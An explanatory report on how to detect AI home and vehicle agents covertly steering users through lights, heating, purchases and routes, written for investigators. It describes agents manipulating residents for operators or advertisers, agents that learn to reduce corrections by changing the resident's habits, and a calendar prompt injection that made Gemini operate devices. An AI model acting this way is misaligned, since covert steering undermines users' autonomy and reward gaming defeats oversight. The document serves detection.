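# Detecting covert influence by AI agents that control a home or vehicle

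## What it means for an agent to influence someone through their surroundings

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions on devices, bookings or purchases for a user, often without asking each time. Agents now run parts of some homes and cars, and their actions can change a person's behaviour without giving that person any message to read. For example, one evening an agent dims the living-room lights at half past nine, lets the room cool by two degrees, moves a reminder about a tax form to the next morning, and reorders washing powder in a brand the household has never bought. The resident goes to bed forty minutes earlier than usual and has switched brands. Nobody argued with them or stopped them from doing anything, and if asked about the early night, they would probably say they were tired.

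These four actions may be innocent. The person may like a dim room in the evening, and the shop may have run out of the usual powder. But the same actions could serve the operator (the company that runs the agent or the device platform it acts through) or a manufacturer that wants to sell more washing powder, and detection means distinguishing these cases from the innocent ones.

### What agents can control in late 2026

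Products already on sale could produce most of that evening. Google's release notes for Google Home (Google, 2026) include sample commands for having its Gemini assistant dim the bedroom lights, put the house into an eco mode, warm a living room or move a workout back an hour. Since May, users have also been able to describe an event in ordinary words, such as someone taking out the trash, and have a camera trigger other devices when it detects that event. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google added home keys and wider automation controls in November. *SwitchBot just launched an AI smart home assistant* (Wilmot, 2026) describes SwitchBot's assistant, which creates automations from everyday language.

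Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, is more involved in spending. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reported in July that it offers voice checkout for bookings, and since October it can book holidays through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO. The rollout in cars is less advanced. Google is bringing Personal Intelligence, Gemini's personalisation feature, to Android Auto, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, expected cars with Google's own software to follow within months. General Motors began adding Gemini to its vehicles earlier in 2026 and, according to Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, planned a second assistant of its own before the end of the year.

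Nearly all of these functions start with the user, who speaks a command or writes the automation. One exception in Google's notes is a Nest thermostat setting that takes outdoor temperature into account by itself, though the user can override it (manually reverse the change) with one tap. An agent that reorders washing powder unprompted goes further than voice checkout, which still begins with a request. But requests leave many details open. "A little warmer" doesn't specify a setpoint (the temperature a thermostat aims for), and a request for three days by the sea doesn't specify a hotel. Influence can enter when someone or something fills in these details, even if the user gave the order.

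### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The usual definitions come from philosophy and law. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) start from the idea that you can influence a person's decision either by changing their options or by changing how they understand them. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work longer hours. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out late, so longer days would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because the staff can see what she is doing, weigh it and refuse.

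If she threatens to fire them, she has moved to coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative. The staff still make the decision in a limited sense, and could explain afterwards exactly why. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of someone's power to decide. They write that coerced people feel used, while manipulated people feel played and may not fully understand why they acted as they did.

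The overtime pay example shows that changing a person's circumstances is not manipulative in itself. The same applies to an agent that controls a home or car. Cooling a room, for example, only changes a person's circumstances, though concealment would make it manipulative.

Good intentions do not rule out manipulation either. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, the temptation is bad but open, and the drinker still makes their own choice. Other friends, who want to help, post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know the person will see them, but do not say why. The person stays sober. On their account, these friends have manipulated the person into a better decision, because what matters is whether the person is aware of the influence.

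Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, apply these definitions to agents and give more weight to whose interests an action serves. Their article reports the judgements of thirty experts at a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026 and contains no measurements of how agents behave. In their example, an agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may support the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same nudge may be exploitative manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. The workshop concluded that current frameworks cannot yet reliably distinguish between support, persuasion and manipulation.

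The two accounts treat secret help differently. Susser and colleagues count it as manipulation, whereas in the standing-up example a benefit to the user counts in the agent's favour. Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has to be hidden, since a guilt trip, for instance, can work openly. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), ties online manipulation to exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, which dimming a lamp may or may not do.

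An investigator can start work without resolving these disputes. Covert influence is a broader and more neutral term. It means a change in a person's behaviour brought about by means that they have not been told about and are unlikely to notice. Whether a case is also manipulation, or breaks a law, is a separate judgement that requires more facts.

### Three explanations for one log entry

Suppose the home keeps a time-stamped log of each action, who or what took it, and what prompted it. One entry reads "21:40, living room, setpoint lowered from 21 to 19 degrees, source: agent." At least three different sequences of events could have produced this entry.

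An agent that lowers the heating in the evening may be adapting to the user, who has turned it down at about that hour for the past month. Or the user may have switched on an energy-saving mode whose description mentions cooler evenings. In that case the agent is steering in a sense, because it chooses actions to reduce consumption and the user did not ask for this particular one, but the user openly agreed to the aim. The remaining possibility is that the agent lowers the heating because the user has tended to go to bed earlier when the rooms are cooler, which suits the operator, and nobody has told the user. This is covert influence if the user does go to bed earlier because of the change.

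These cases can also overlap. An agent that cools the room, sees the user leave for bed and stores this as a preference for cool evenings is adapting to behaviour it helped to produce. After a few weeks, its record of the user's "habits" would appear to justify the cooling.

Three questions help to sort such entries: did anyone tell the user, would the user endorse the action, and who gains from it?

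| Why the agent lowered the heating | Did anyone tell the user? | Would the user endorse it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed the user's own habit | Perhaps not | Probably | The user |
| The user had chosen an energy-saving mode | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the description | The user, and possibly the energy supplier |
| Cooler rooms lead to earlier nights, which suit the operator | No | Unknown until someone asks | The operator |

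Disclosure to the user has to include the purpose. A user who reads in the terms of service that the agent "may adjust connected devices" learns what the agent can do but not why it would do it. Jenkins and colleagues add that most consent systems assume the user agrees once to one stated purpose, while a single task given to an agent can set off a long series of smaller actions. They argue that asking at every step would not work either, because people get used to such requests and stop giving informed consent, as has happened with cookie banners. In practice, many users will have agreed once, some time ago, to something slightly different from what the agent is now doing.

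The martini story suggests a practical way to test whether someone endorses an influence, which is to explain what the agent did and why, and see whether they object. It is best to do this early, because someone who has had months of early nights may have come to like them, and their approval would then be partly a product of the influence. In a shared home it is also unclear whom to ask, since the lights dim for everyone in the room and perhaps only one of those people set up the agent.

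Gain is the easiest of the three both to investigate from outside and to read too much into. More than one party usually benefits from an action, as the energy-saving mode shows. A company that profits has a motive, which is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

Influence is covert if nobody told the user about it, even if it helps them. How much it matters depends partly on whether the user would endorse it and who gains from it. In the evening described at the start, the washing powder deserves attention first, because a seller gains and the user never chose the brand. The lights are harder to judge, because many people would endorse dim lights at half past nine and it is not obvious who else would profit from them. Answering the three questions does not establish that the lights affected bedtime, since the person may have slept badly the night before.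 Showing that they did requires counterfactual evidence of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or not at all.

### How an outside interest could reach the room

When someone other than the user gains, we still need to find out how that interest came to affect the agent's behaviour. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish four influence problems. First, people may use their agents against other people, including members of their own household. Second, agents may themselves steer the people they deal with in ways that undermine free choice. Third, hostile outsiders may take over an agent, for example by planting instructions in material that it reads (prompt injection). Fourth, parties with no hostile intent, such as advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, may shape what an agent does through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.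 For example, a business could pay for a navigation system to favour a particular route.

Any of the four could produce the log entry at 21:40, but they call for different safeguards. Removing an intruder's instructions, for example, does not change a default that the operator chose on purpose. The workshop's experts also thought that slight, persistent influences may be more dangerous than open attacks, because they build up without people noticing. That worry is reasonable and closely matches the evening of lights and heating, but no one at the workshop had measured the effect.

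Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, gives a more mechanical account of how surroundings could guide someone without their noticing. The paper discusses eyewear that blends computer-generated objects and light into the wearer's view of a real place. In a shop, such a system could make the aisle with the expensive goods look slightly brighter to one customer, or put a virtual barrier in front of another aisle. Rosenberg uses the term "intellimorphic environments" for environments that adapt to an individual in order to influence them.

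Rosenberg uses a thermostat to explain the feedback loop behind this kind of influence. A thermostat measures the temperature of a house, compares it with the setpoint and switches the heater on or off. In the loop Rosenberg fears, the person replaces the house and a sponsor's objective replaces the setpoint. The system tries to influence the person, detects their reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

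Parts of this apply to a home without any eyewear, since a home agent controls real lamps and radiators. Google's camera-triggered automations already link what a camera detects to what other devices do, although the user writes the rule and no outside objective is involved. The feedback loop in a home would be much slower and cruder, because the agent might learn from one bedtime a night and the occasional override, while Rosenberg's eyewear could track a wearer's gaze and pupils from moment to moment. Rosenberg reports no experiment, so the claim that a brighter aisle would draw customers without their noticing still needs support from studies of lighting and behaviour.

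### Why there is nothing to read

Manipulation in conversation is hard to detect even though there are words to examine. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a detector on simulated chats with older models. The detector missed 73% of the manipulative assistants when it gave yes-or-no verdicts and 20% when it scored each chat instead. When an agent acts through a lamp or a thermostat, there is no flattery or false statement to find. A thermostat setting of 19 degrees looks the same whatever the reason for it, and each action is trivial on its own. Any evidence lies in the pattern of many actions and in what the person did after them.

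The ride-hailing company Uber has used both methods on its drivers. Susser and colleagues recount how drivers who tried to log out received messages such as "Are you sure you want to go offline?" A driver can read that, resent it, and show it to a journalist. Uber's app also lined up the next ride request before the current ride had ended, which changed what would happen if the driver did nothing, without presenting any argument. To tell what difference this made, an outsider would need to know how the app worked and how long drivers would otherwise have stayed on the road.

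The ride queue is also the closest thing to a documented case, but the match is loose because a company, not an AI agent, designed the feature, and it was for workers. Neither Jenkins and colleagues nor Rosenberg describes a deployed agent that steered its user through lights, heating, schedules or purchases on its own initiative. The case for looking for this kind of influence rests on what current products can do, expert judgement and analogy. So far there is no direct evidence that the practice is common, but few cases would come to light even if it were, because a change such as a dimmed lamp gives the user nothing to complain about.

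## Where the steering could come from

An investigator who has no complaints to work from can start by asking who or what could gain from steering. An agent steers a user when it chooses actions because of where they lead the user, rather than because the user asked for them or would endorse them. The steering could come from the way developers trained the agent, from the business interests of the operator or of a company that pays the operator, or from an outsider who slips instructions to the agent.

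### Rewarding an agent for fewer corrections

Developers can train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours those that earned more. To reward a home agent for satisfying its user, developers need a measurable proxy for satisfaction. Overrides are an obvious candidate, since a person who turns the heating back up was presumably unhappy that the agent had turned it down.

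Suppose the agent loses a point for every override. A resident who likes 21 degrees and keeps finding the room at 19 might override the agent ten times in a month. The agent could reduce the overrides to one by learning to set 21. But they would fall just as far if the resident got used to 19, started spending evenings in another room, or gave up because the agent always lowered the temperature again. The agent's score would be the same in each case, because it depends only on the number of overrides.

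*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem, in which a learning system's own behaviour changes the mix of inputs it receives, such as users and their clicks. Its main example is a news recommender that is rewarded for predicting clicks. The recommender can get better at predicting, or it can make clicks easier to predict by driving some readers away or changing what the remaining readers like. A home agent's inputs include the resident's habits, so it can likewise get better at predicting those habits or make them easier to predict.

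Some shifts of this kind are welcome. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alert, which is meant to change how people drive. If a user asks an agent for help getting to bed earlier, the agent also has to change the user's behaviour. Problems arise when the developer specifies a goal, such as few overrides, but not which ways of reaching it are acceptable.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three things that are easy to confuse. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough ability and training, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An agent may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through luck or because it is not yet capable enough, so a clean record so far is weak evidence about what its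 training rewards.

### Two small tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which learning methods reveal such incentives. In each, a learner can score well either in the intended way or by changing its own future conditions.

In the first test, the learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this bad prediction now and benefits from an easier task later.

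The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next, so always defecting earns minus half a point per round, while always cooperating earns zero. The researchers set the learner to care only about the current round, so it ought to defect. If it cooperates, it is responding to the longer-term incentive that they meant to hide from it. The equivalent in a home would be an agent that accepts a few extra overrides this week and, as a result, has a resident who rarely overrides it later.

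Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the scoring rule was unchanged. This didn't require any copy to plan. A copy that happened to cooperate met better conditions in the next round, so it tended to score well when the copies were compared, and the procedure then duplicated it.

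Failure sometimes occurred without this kind of selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs of the second test, although it too was supposed to value only immediate reward. Because the learner had usually cooperated on the previous move as well, its estimates credited the current move with reward that the previous move had produced.

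Operators may run something similar to population-based training without realizing it. A company that tries several versions of an agent, keeps the one with the fewest overrides after a month and builds the next version from it is selecting for long-term results, even if each version is meant only to get the next setting right. This is an inference from tests by Krueger and colleagues, who used very small learners, not the language models behind current home assistants.

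They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from conditions it created. This cut failures to near the ordinary level in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and very frequent comparisons. It did not work well in a larger simulation of a news service. Unlike the swapped learners, a personal agent may keep learning in the same home for years.

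In the news simulation, the researchers assumed from the start that showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. A weak agent may therefore look harmless only because it is not yet good enough to find the shortcut of changing people's interests.

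### A simulated home and its residents

Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated an agent much like the one that loses a point for every override. Their agent is a Q-learning program that observes the temperature, the humidity and what the resident is doing, and can adjust the temperature and humidity. It loses a point whenever the simulated resident changes either one.

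The person is also a learning program. It chooses between resting, leisure and a workout, and it gets reward for continuing an activity and usually a penalty for stopping. Being too hot or too cold reduces its reward. The researchers trained the home on person A, who represents the average resident, and then tried it with three others. Person B prefers slightly different temperatures. Persons C and D are fussier about comfort and get extra reward, as a kind of relief, when they leave an activity in uncomfortable conditions. C's temperature needs are also nearly the reverse of A's, because the researchers made C's body produce the most heat at rest.

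| Simulated person | Steps spent adjusting, without the smart home | With it | Mean reward, without the smart home | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The home served A and B well. C spent more time adjusting the settings, earned much less reward and began abandoning activities partway through. Inside the program, C's estimate of the gain from finishing an activity had fallen, and its estimate of the gain available elsewhere had risen. The two learners then made things worse for each other, because C kept switching before the home could learn what it wanted during any one activity, and so had to correct the home for longer.

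C corrected the home more because C differed from the average person on whom the researchers had trained it. Suman and colleagues set out to test whether a smart home could exploit its residents for reward, but the results for C do not show this. The home lost a point for every correction, so the extra corrections left both C and the home worse off. An agent can therefore change what somebody does without anyone gaining from it. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour it would encourage, which can still occur by accident.

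Person A is the harder case for an investigator. A's adjustments fell by almost half because the home had learned A's preferences, but they would also have fallen if A had given up on correcting the home. In the simulation, an investigator can tell the difference because A kept completing every activity. In a real home, an investigator who saw only the number of adjustments would need to find out what else changed over the same period.

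In one passage, Suman and colleagues write that D's reward rose and its adjustment steps fell, but their results table shows the opposite for both. The table is probably right, because their summary of the experiments describes D as switching often and taking relatively long to adjust the settings.

The researchers also put two people in the same home. When C lived with A, C's erratic behaviour disappeared, apparently because the two timed their activities so that they wanted similar temperatures at once. It returned when the researchers narrowed the range that both found comfortable. In another pairing, the home adapted more to B, who corrected it more often than A did. In a real household, a resident who rarely corrects the agent might therefore seem to be the target of steering when the agent has just had more feedback from someone else.

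Both the agent and the resident in this simulation were computer programs, and real people have reasons for leaving a room that no reward function includes. The simulation shows that a plausible training objective can disturb a resident's behaviour without anyone intending it, but not how often that happens in real homes or how large the effect would be.

### Operators and the businesses that pay them

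An operator that wants to steer people can write the preference directly into the software, without relying on a learning algorithm to find a profitable action. Patents on vehicle routes describe in unusual detail how this might work.

*Vehicle Routing Service for Autonomous Vehicle Ride Service* (2025) is a US patent application published on 3 April 2025. The copy on the patent site IPIQ lists no applicant. It describes a robotaxi service that finds the fastest route and alternatives that are not too much slower. In the worked example, the limit is 120% of the fastest time, so a 20-minute trip could take up to 24 minutes. Businesses near each route bid to show the rider an advertisement or offer, and the service sends the car along the route with the highest total or the highest single bid.

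| Route | Bids along it | Highest single bid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25, $1.00 | $1.25 | $2.25 |
| 2 | $1.25, $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.25 |
| 3 | $1.25, $0.75, $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.50 |

The service chooses Route 2 if it goes by the highest single bid, and Route 3 if it goes by the total of the bids. The application suggests the first method for short trips, where there is time for only one promotion. A more elaborate version multiplies each bid by the chance that the rider will accept the offer, estimated from their profile and past choices. Someone who often accepts coffee offers could then be driven past more coffee shops. Businesses could also connect their tills to the system, so that a café's bid rises automatically when it is quiet.

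Some of this is visible to the rider, who sees the promotions on a screen or phone, can dismiss them, and in some versions can set how close to the route a business must be. But the rider cannot tell from an advertisement for a doughnut shop that the advertiser's money helped determine the route. The application is also inconsistent about whether detours during the ride require the rider's consent. In several passages the rider accepts an offer before the car changes course, but in one of the legal claims the car diverts once the expected payment passes a threshold, with no mention of consent.

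An earlier patent, *Method and system for advertising on shuttle services* (2024), comes closer to covert influence. It describes a shuttle service in which a business pays to influence the route. Patent Leaderboard's page on one of the inventors, *Perry Robinson MacNeille*, lists the patent under Ford and names Yimin Liu as co-inventor. The system picks the route that passes the most other places of the same type as the paying business. Passengers on their way to a stop near a particular coffee shop would ride past several other coffee shops first. The aim is priming, which means exposing people to something so that related ideas come to mind more easily and affect what they do next.

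The patent extends the same idea to the inside of the vehicle. The shuttle could dim its lights, make them warmer and release a smell of coffee as it nears the stop. In the patent's first group of claims, showing passengers an advertisement is optional, so the broadest version would cover a ride on which nobody sees the name of the company that paid. The patent relies on "the notion that environmental priming can influence behavior", an assumption that experiments would have to test.

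A detour for advertising can also be a fair trade. *Systems and Methods for Intelligent Ad-Based Routing* (Newell, 2023), a patent owned by the television company DISH Network, describes in its abstract routes that range from the most direct to a "major detour", which is the most cost-effective. A US patent examiner later rejected a follow-up application, and Prosecution Insights reproduces the decision under the same title. The examiner read the claims as covering a user who selects a longer route with more advertising in return for a cheaper ride. That resembles the car dealer's offer of overtime pay, since the rider knows the terms and can refuse. The car might follow exactly the same streets as in the bidding system, and the only difference would be that the rider knows why.

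None of these documents shows that anyone has put such a system on the road, and companies patent many things they never build. The Register's *Google patents ROBO-TAXIS to ferry punters into advertiser's shops* covered a 2014 Google patent on free or discounted rides to advertisers' premises and noted that the service existed only on paper. According to Fortune (2024), Ford said of a different advertising patent that patent applications do not indicate its business or product plans. Still, Ford has had an interest in the revenue. *Method and System for Advertising on Shuttle Services*, a later application with the same abstract as the shuttle patent, appeared in January 2025. A Ford executive also told MIT Technology Review that several companies were keen to put their content in autonomous vehicles and would pay to do so.

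The patents are useful to investigators mainly as a guide to what to look for. In the bidding system, the software finds several options that the user would accept and chooses between them based on payment. An agent could pick a washing powder or a hotel by the same rule. Each choice would be defensible on its own. A 24-minute trip, for example, is not outrageous, and traffic could explain it. Over many trips and purchases, though, the choices would favour whoever was paying, and audits can test for that. Such a system also has to process bids and send invoices, so records of the motive should exist, even if an outsider needs legal powers to see them.

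### Outsiders who plant instructions

An outsider with no contract with the operator and no role in training can still steer an agent that acts on text from strangers. Researchers from Tel Aviv University demonstrated this in 2025 with Google's Gemini assistant. TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore* describes how they hid instructions in a calendar entry, which Gemini read when the user asked for a summary of the day's events. Gemini later operated lights, shutters and a boiler without the user asking it to. The researchers told Google, which sped up the release of new protections, including closer checks on calendar events and extra confirmation before sensitive actions.

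The demonstration shows that an outsider could reach devices in a home through an agent, but it did not test covert influence, and a resident would probably notice a boiler that switches itself on. Someone who wanted to change a resident's habits would need smaller actions, repeated over weeks, and a way to see whether they worked. That is a lot of effort for a stranger, who would more plausibly want to steal or cause disruption. People who know the resident may have stronger reasons to influence them, and another member of the household may be able to edit the shared calendar without breaking into anything.

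Small actions could also get past the new protections, since a confirmation step for sensitive actions may not cover slightly dimming a lamp. The log could be misleading too, because an entry that reads "source: agent" would correctly show that the agent carried out the action but leave out the person responsible. According to TechRadar, the delay between reading the instructions and acting on them also made it harder to tell where the actions came from. An investigator would need to know what the agent had read beforehand, as well as what it did.

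### Telling the sources apart

The scale and timing of a change are the first clues to its source. A flaw in training should affect many homes that run the same version of the agent, and may appear soon after an update. Paid influence should favor whoever is paying and fade when the campaign ends. Planted instructions are more likely to affect one household or account, and to take effect suddenly.

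These patterns can overlap, partly because the operator usually chooses the training objective. An agent rewarded for revenue may come to favour expensive brands even if no rule names them and no bid is on file. An outsider could also plant the same instructions in thousands of calendars at once. The traces in the table below follow from how each mechanism would work. They are leads to check, because most of them can also have innocent causes.

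| Source | Possible motive | Trace it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | None in the human sense; the agent scores higher when, for example, overrides fall | Similar changes in many homes, perhaps after an update; fewer overrides alongside other changes in the residents' habits |
| Operator | More revenue, lower costs or longer use of the service | Rules, defaults or training targets that favour the operator when several options would suit the user |
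| Paying business | More customers or more exposure | Bids, contracts and invoices; routes or purchases that shift when payments start, stop or change |
| Outsider who plants instructions | Theft, disruption or influence over a particular person | Device actions that match no request, soon after the agent read a message, calendar entry or web page from outside |

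## How much surroundings change behaviour, and what people notice

An outside party can steer someone through their home only if the lights, temperatures and defaults that the agent controls change what that person does. The size of the change also determines how much data an investigator needs to detect it. Suppose a resident's bedtime has a standard deviation of 45 minutes, and the investigator compares nights when the agent controls the lights with nights when it does not. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² nights for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation.

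Detecting an agent that brought bedtime forward by 30 minutes would therefore take about 36 nights of each kind. A 15-minute shift would take 144 of each, and a 10-minute shift would take 324 of each, or nearly two years altogether. The rule treats nights as independent, but a late night often affects the next one, so the real numbers could be higher.

The evidence on how much surroundings are likely to change behaviour comes from experiments with thermostats, lamps and shops. Most of the evidence on whether people notice such changes comes from laboratory studies. None of this research involves an AI agent acting on its own initiative.

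### Temperature defaults

Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, ran a randomised experiment in an OECD office building. During the winter heating season, they changed the default on office thermostats (the setting that applies unless the user changes it) and observed the settings employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average.

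The researchers attributed 65% of this effect, or about 0.25°C, to the behaviour of the people in the offices. Some of the rest may reflect the thermostats' maximum setting, which the researchers accounted for in their models. If an agent changes a default but leaves the user free to choose any temperature, 0.25°C is probably the better estimate of the effect.

Lowering the default thermostat setting by 1°C reduced the settings employees chose more than lowering it by 2°C did. An operator that wanted cooler rooms might therefore achieve more with a smaller cut, which would also be harder to notice. Employees who had adjusted their thermostats more often before the experiment were less affected by the default. Steering may therefore be hard to detect from override records, because the people who override most may be those the default influences least, while those it influences more may leave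 few overrides to examine.

The working-paper version, *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, also found no difference in the pattern between shared and single offices. Homes might differ from both, since residents usually pay for their own heating.

In a larger experiment, *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) varied the default temperature in 566 dorm rooms at the University of Delaware and how often the thermostat returned to it. Here too, the default influenced residents' settings in every version. A follow-up survey suggested three main reasons: the effort of repeatedly changing the setting, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how the thermostat worked. Some residents kept the default because they did not believe they could change it.

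These reasons matter more to an investigator than the average effect because they are evidence from real rooms that people can leave a thermostat alone without preferring its temperature. In a separate winter experiment, more efficient heating setpoints cut the energy use and running costs of the rooms' heating units by about 28%, and resetting the default every week saved about another 9%. Whoever pays the energy bill could therefore gain just by repeatedly resetting the default. Residents' opinions of the experiment were neutral to slightly positive, so complaints would not have revealed the effect.

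By contrast, *Nudges for People Who Think*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, reports no systematic relation between default thermostat settings and the settings people chose. The choices were hypothetical, and the defaults ranged from 14 to 32°C. Participants said they thought mainly about comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. A second experiment gave a reason for the default, such as comfort, money or the environment, but choices shifted only slightly and the suspicion remained.

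The difference probably comes from what people had to do. In the hypothetical task, everyone had to think about the temperature and name one, and choosing 21 took no more effort than accepting 32. In the offices and dorm rooms, people could carry on with their day. An agent that asks "Shall I set it to 19?" puts its user in something like the first situation, while an agent that sets 19 without asking relies on inertia, as the field experiments did. The abstract gives some reason to think that asking protects people, but it provides little evidence about an agent that never asks.

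### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Researchers have disagreed sharply about whether nudges work on average. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and put the average at 0.04.

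Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which makes the average published result too high. The correction depends on statistical assumptions about the missing studies. The corrected average also combines very different interventions, some of which could work well even if the average is near zero. The OECD and Delaware results do not depend on this average, but they come from only two institutions.

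The dispute matters to an investigator because the size of the effect greatly changes how many people a test needs. By the same rule of thumb as before, a comparison of two groups would need about 87 people in each to detect an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and about 10,000 in each to detect one of 0.04. An operator with millions of users could measure the smaller effect and profit from it, but a single household could never detect it.

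### Evening light and sleep

Light in the evening can suppress melatonin, a hormone that the body releases at night, and delay the body clock. Blue light is especially effective because it activates melanopsin, a pigment in the eye. Cajochen et al. (2022), in *Influence of evening light exposure on polysomnographically assessed night time sleep*, pooled laboratory studies that recorded sleep with instruments, and tested whether light before bed makes people take longer to fall asleep, sleep less efficiently and spend less time in deep sleep.

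*Expanding our insights on how evening light exposure affects human sleep*, from chronobiology.ch, explains that ordinary lux, the standard unit for the light falling on a surface, is a poor guide to these effects. A measure that reflects light's effect on melanopsin was linked to all three outcomes. Between 100 and 1,000 lux on this scale, more light was associated with taking longer to fall asleep and sleeping less efficiently.

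A softly lit living room may already be below that range. In *Adaptive light*, Takemura, Ito and colleagues (2020) developed a way to dim lamps before bed, starting from only 28 ordinary lux at one metre. Warm-coloured light usually measures even lower on the melanopsin scale. Participants' sleepiness ratings did not differ significantly between the final dimming method and constant light over 15 minutes. An agent that slightly dims an already dim room may therefore have very little effect on its user's sleep.

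Larger changes, kept up for longer, may affect behaviour more. *Effects of dynamic bedroom lighting on measures of sleep* compared standard lighting with lighting that changed over the day, in the bedrooms of hospital patients with major depression. In the first week, the two groups fell asleep at about the same time. In the second, patients with the dynamic lighting fell asleep 33 minutes earlier on average, at 21:28 rather than 22:01. Across both weeks, they also spent about 15 minutes less awake during the night.

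The 33 minutes is close to the 40 minutes by which the resident's bedtime moved in the dimmed living room example. But the study followed small groups of patients on a hospital schedule and measured when they fell asleep rather than when they decided to go to bed. An investigator who switched an agent's lighting control on and off every other night could miss an effect that, like this one, took more than a week to appear.

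Another trial put volunteers in a new psychiatric unit in Trondheim, Norway, before it opened to patients. According to *Evening light environments can be designed to consolidate and increase the duration*, they spent five days under evening light with little blue in it and five under the comparison lighting, in random order. *Circadian Rhythms Disrupted by Light at Night and Mistimed Food Intake*, a review, describes what appears to be the same trial. It reports that under the low-blue light, melatonin was suppressed less and rose earlier in the evening, and the volunteers slept longer in total. It calls for longer experiments because each condition lasted only five days.

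Other studies found smaller effects. *Reducing Test Anxiety*, a small randomised trial, compared university students who had bright light in the evening until half past ten with students who had dimmer light. Sleep quality and most measurements from movement trackers did not differ significantly between the groups. The students with dimmer light fell asleep faster on the fifth night than on the first, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

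The signal is weaker still in everyday life. *Associations between light exposure and sleep timing and sleepiness while awake* followed adults in the UK and found no link between evening light and how sleepy people felt. The result was unexpected, because laboratory studies clearly show that evening light makes people more alert. Participants chose when to report their sleepiness, which may have skewed the data. Still, an investigator in a real home would face similar noise, from late meals, work and children as well as from lamps.

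For an ordinary household, an effect between zero and half an hour is plausible, and a few dimmed lamps would more likely produce one in the lower half of that range. Detecting such an effect in one home would take months.

### Music, scent and colour in shops

The patent for a shuttle that would release a smell of coffee near a café relies on the idea that scent can influence customers, which retail researchers have tested for decades. Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl (2017), in *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research*, combined 66 studies of music, scent and colour in shops. Shoppers reported more pleasure, more satisfaction and stronger intentions to buy or return with music or a scent than without. Warm colours produced higher arousal but lower satisfaction than cool ones. The average effects were small to medium.

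Most of these outcomes are ratings, and people who say they will return to a shop do not always do so. Published experiments on shops may also be affected by publication bias, as the nudge studies were. A home agent would usually make a smaller change than adding music to a silent shop, such as switching to a slightly slower playlist. The findings cannot be used to estimate how many extra coffees a smell would sell, but they make it reasonable to include sound and scent in an investigation.

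### Telling two temperatures apart

Whether an influence counts as covert depends partly on whether people notice it, and people are surprisingly good at noticing temperature differences when they try. In *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature* (Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues, 2023), 26 people walked between four climate chambers kept between 23 and 25°C. Each person made 120 comparisons, standing in one chamber for five seconds and then in another for five seconds before saying whether the second was warmer or colder.

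Participants were right 75% of the time when the difference was 0.38°C and 95% of the time when it was 0.92°C. The 0.38°C figure matches the OECD result only by coincidence. Individuals varied a good deal. One person stopped making mistakes about warmer chambers once the difference passed 0.31°C, while another needed 1.85°C.

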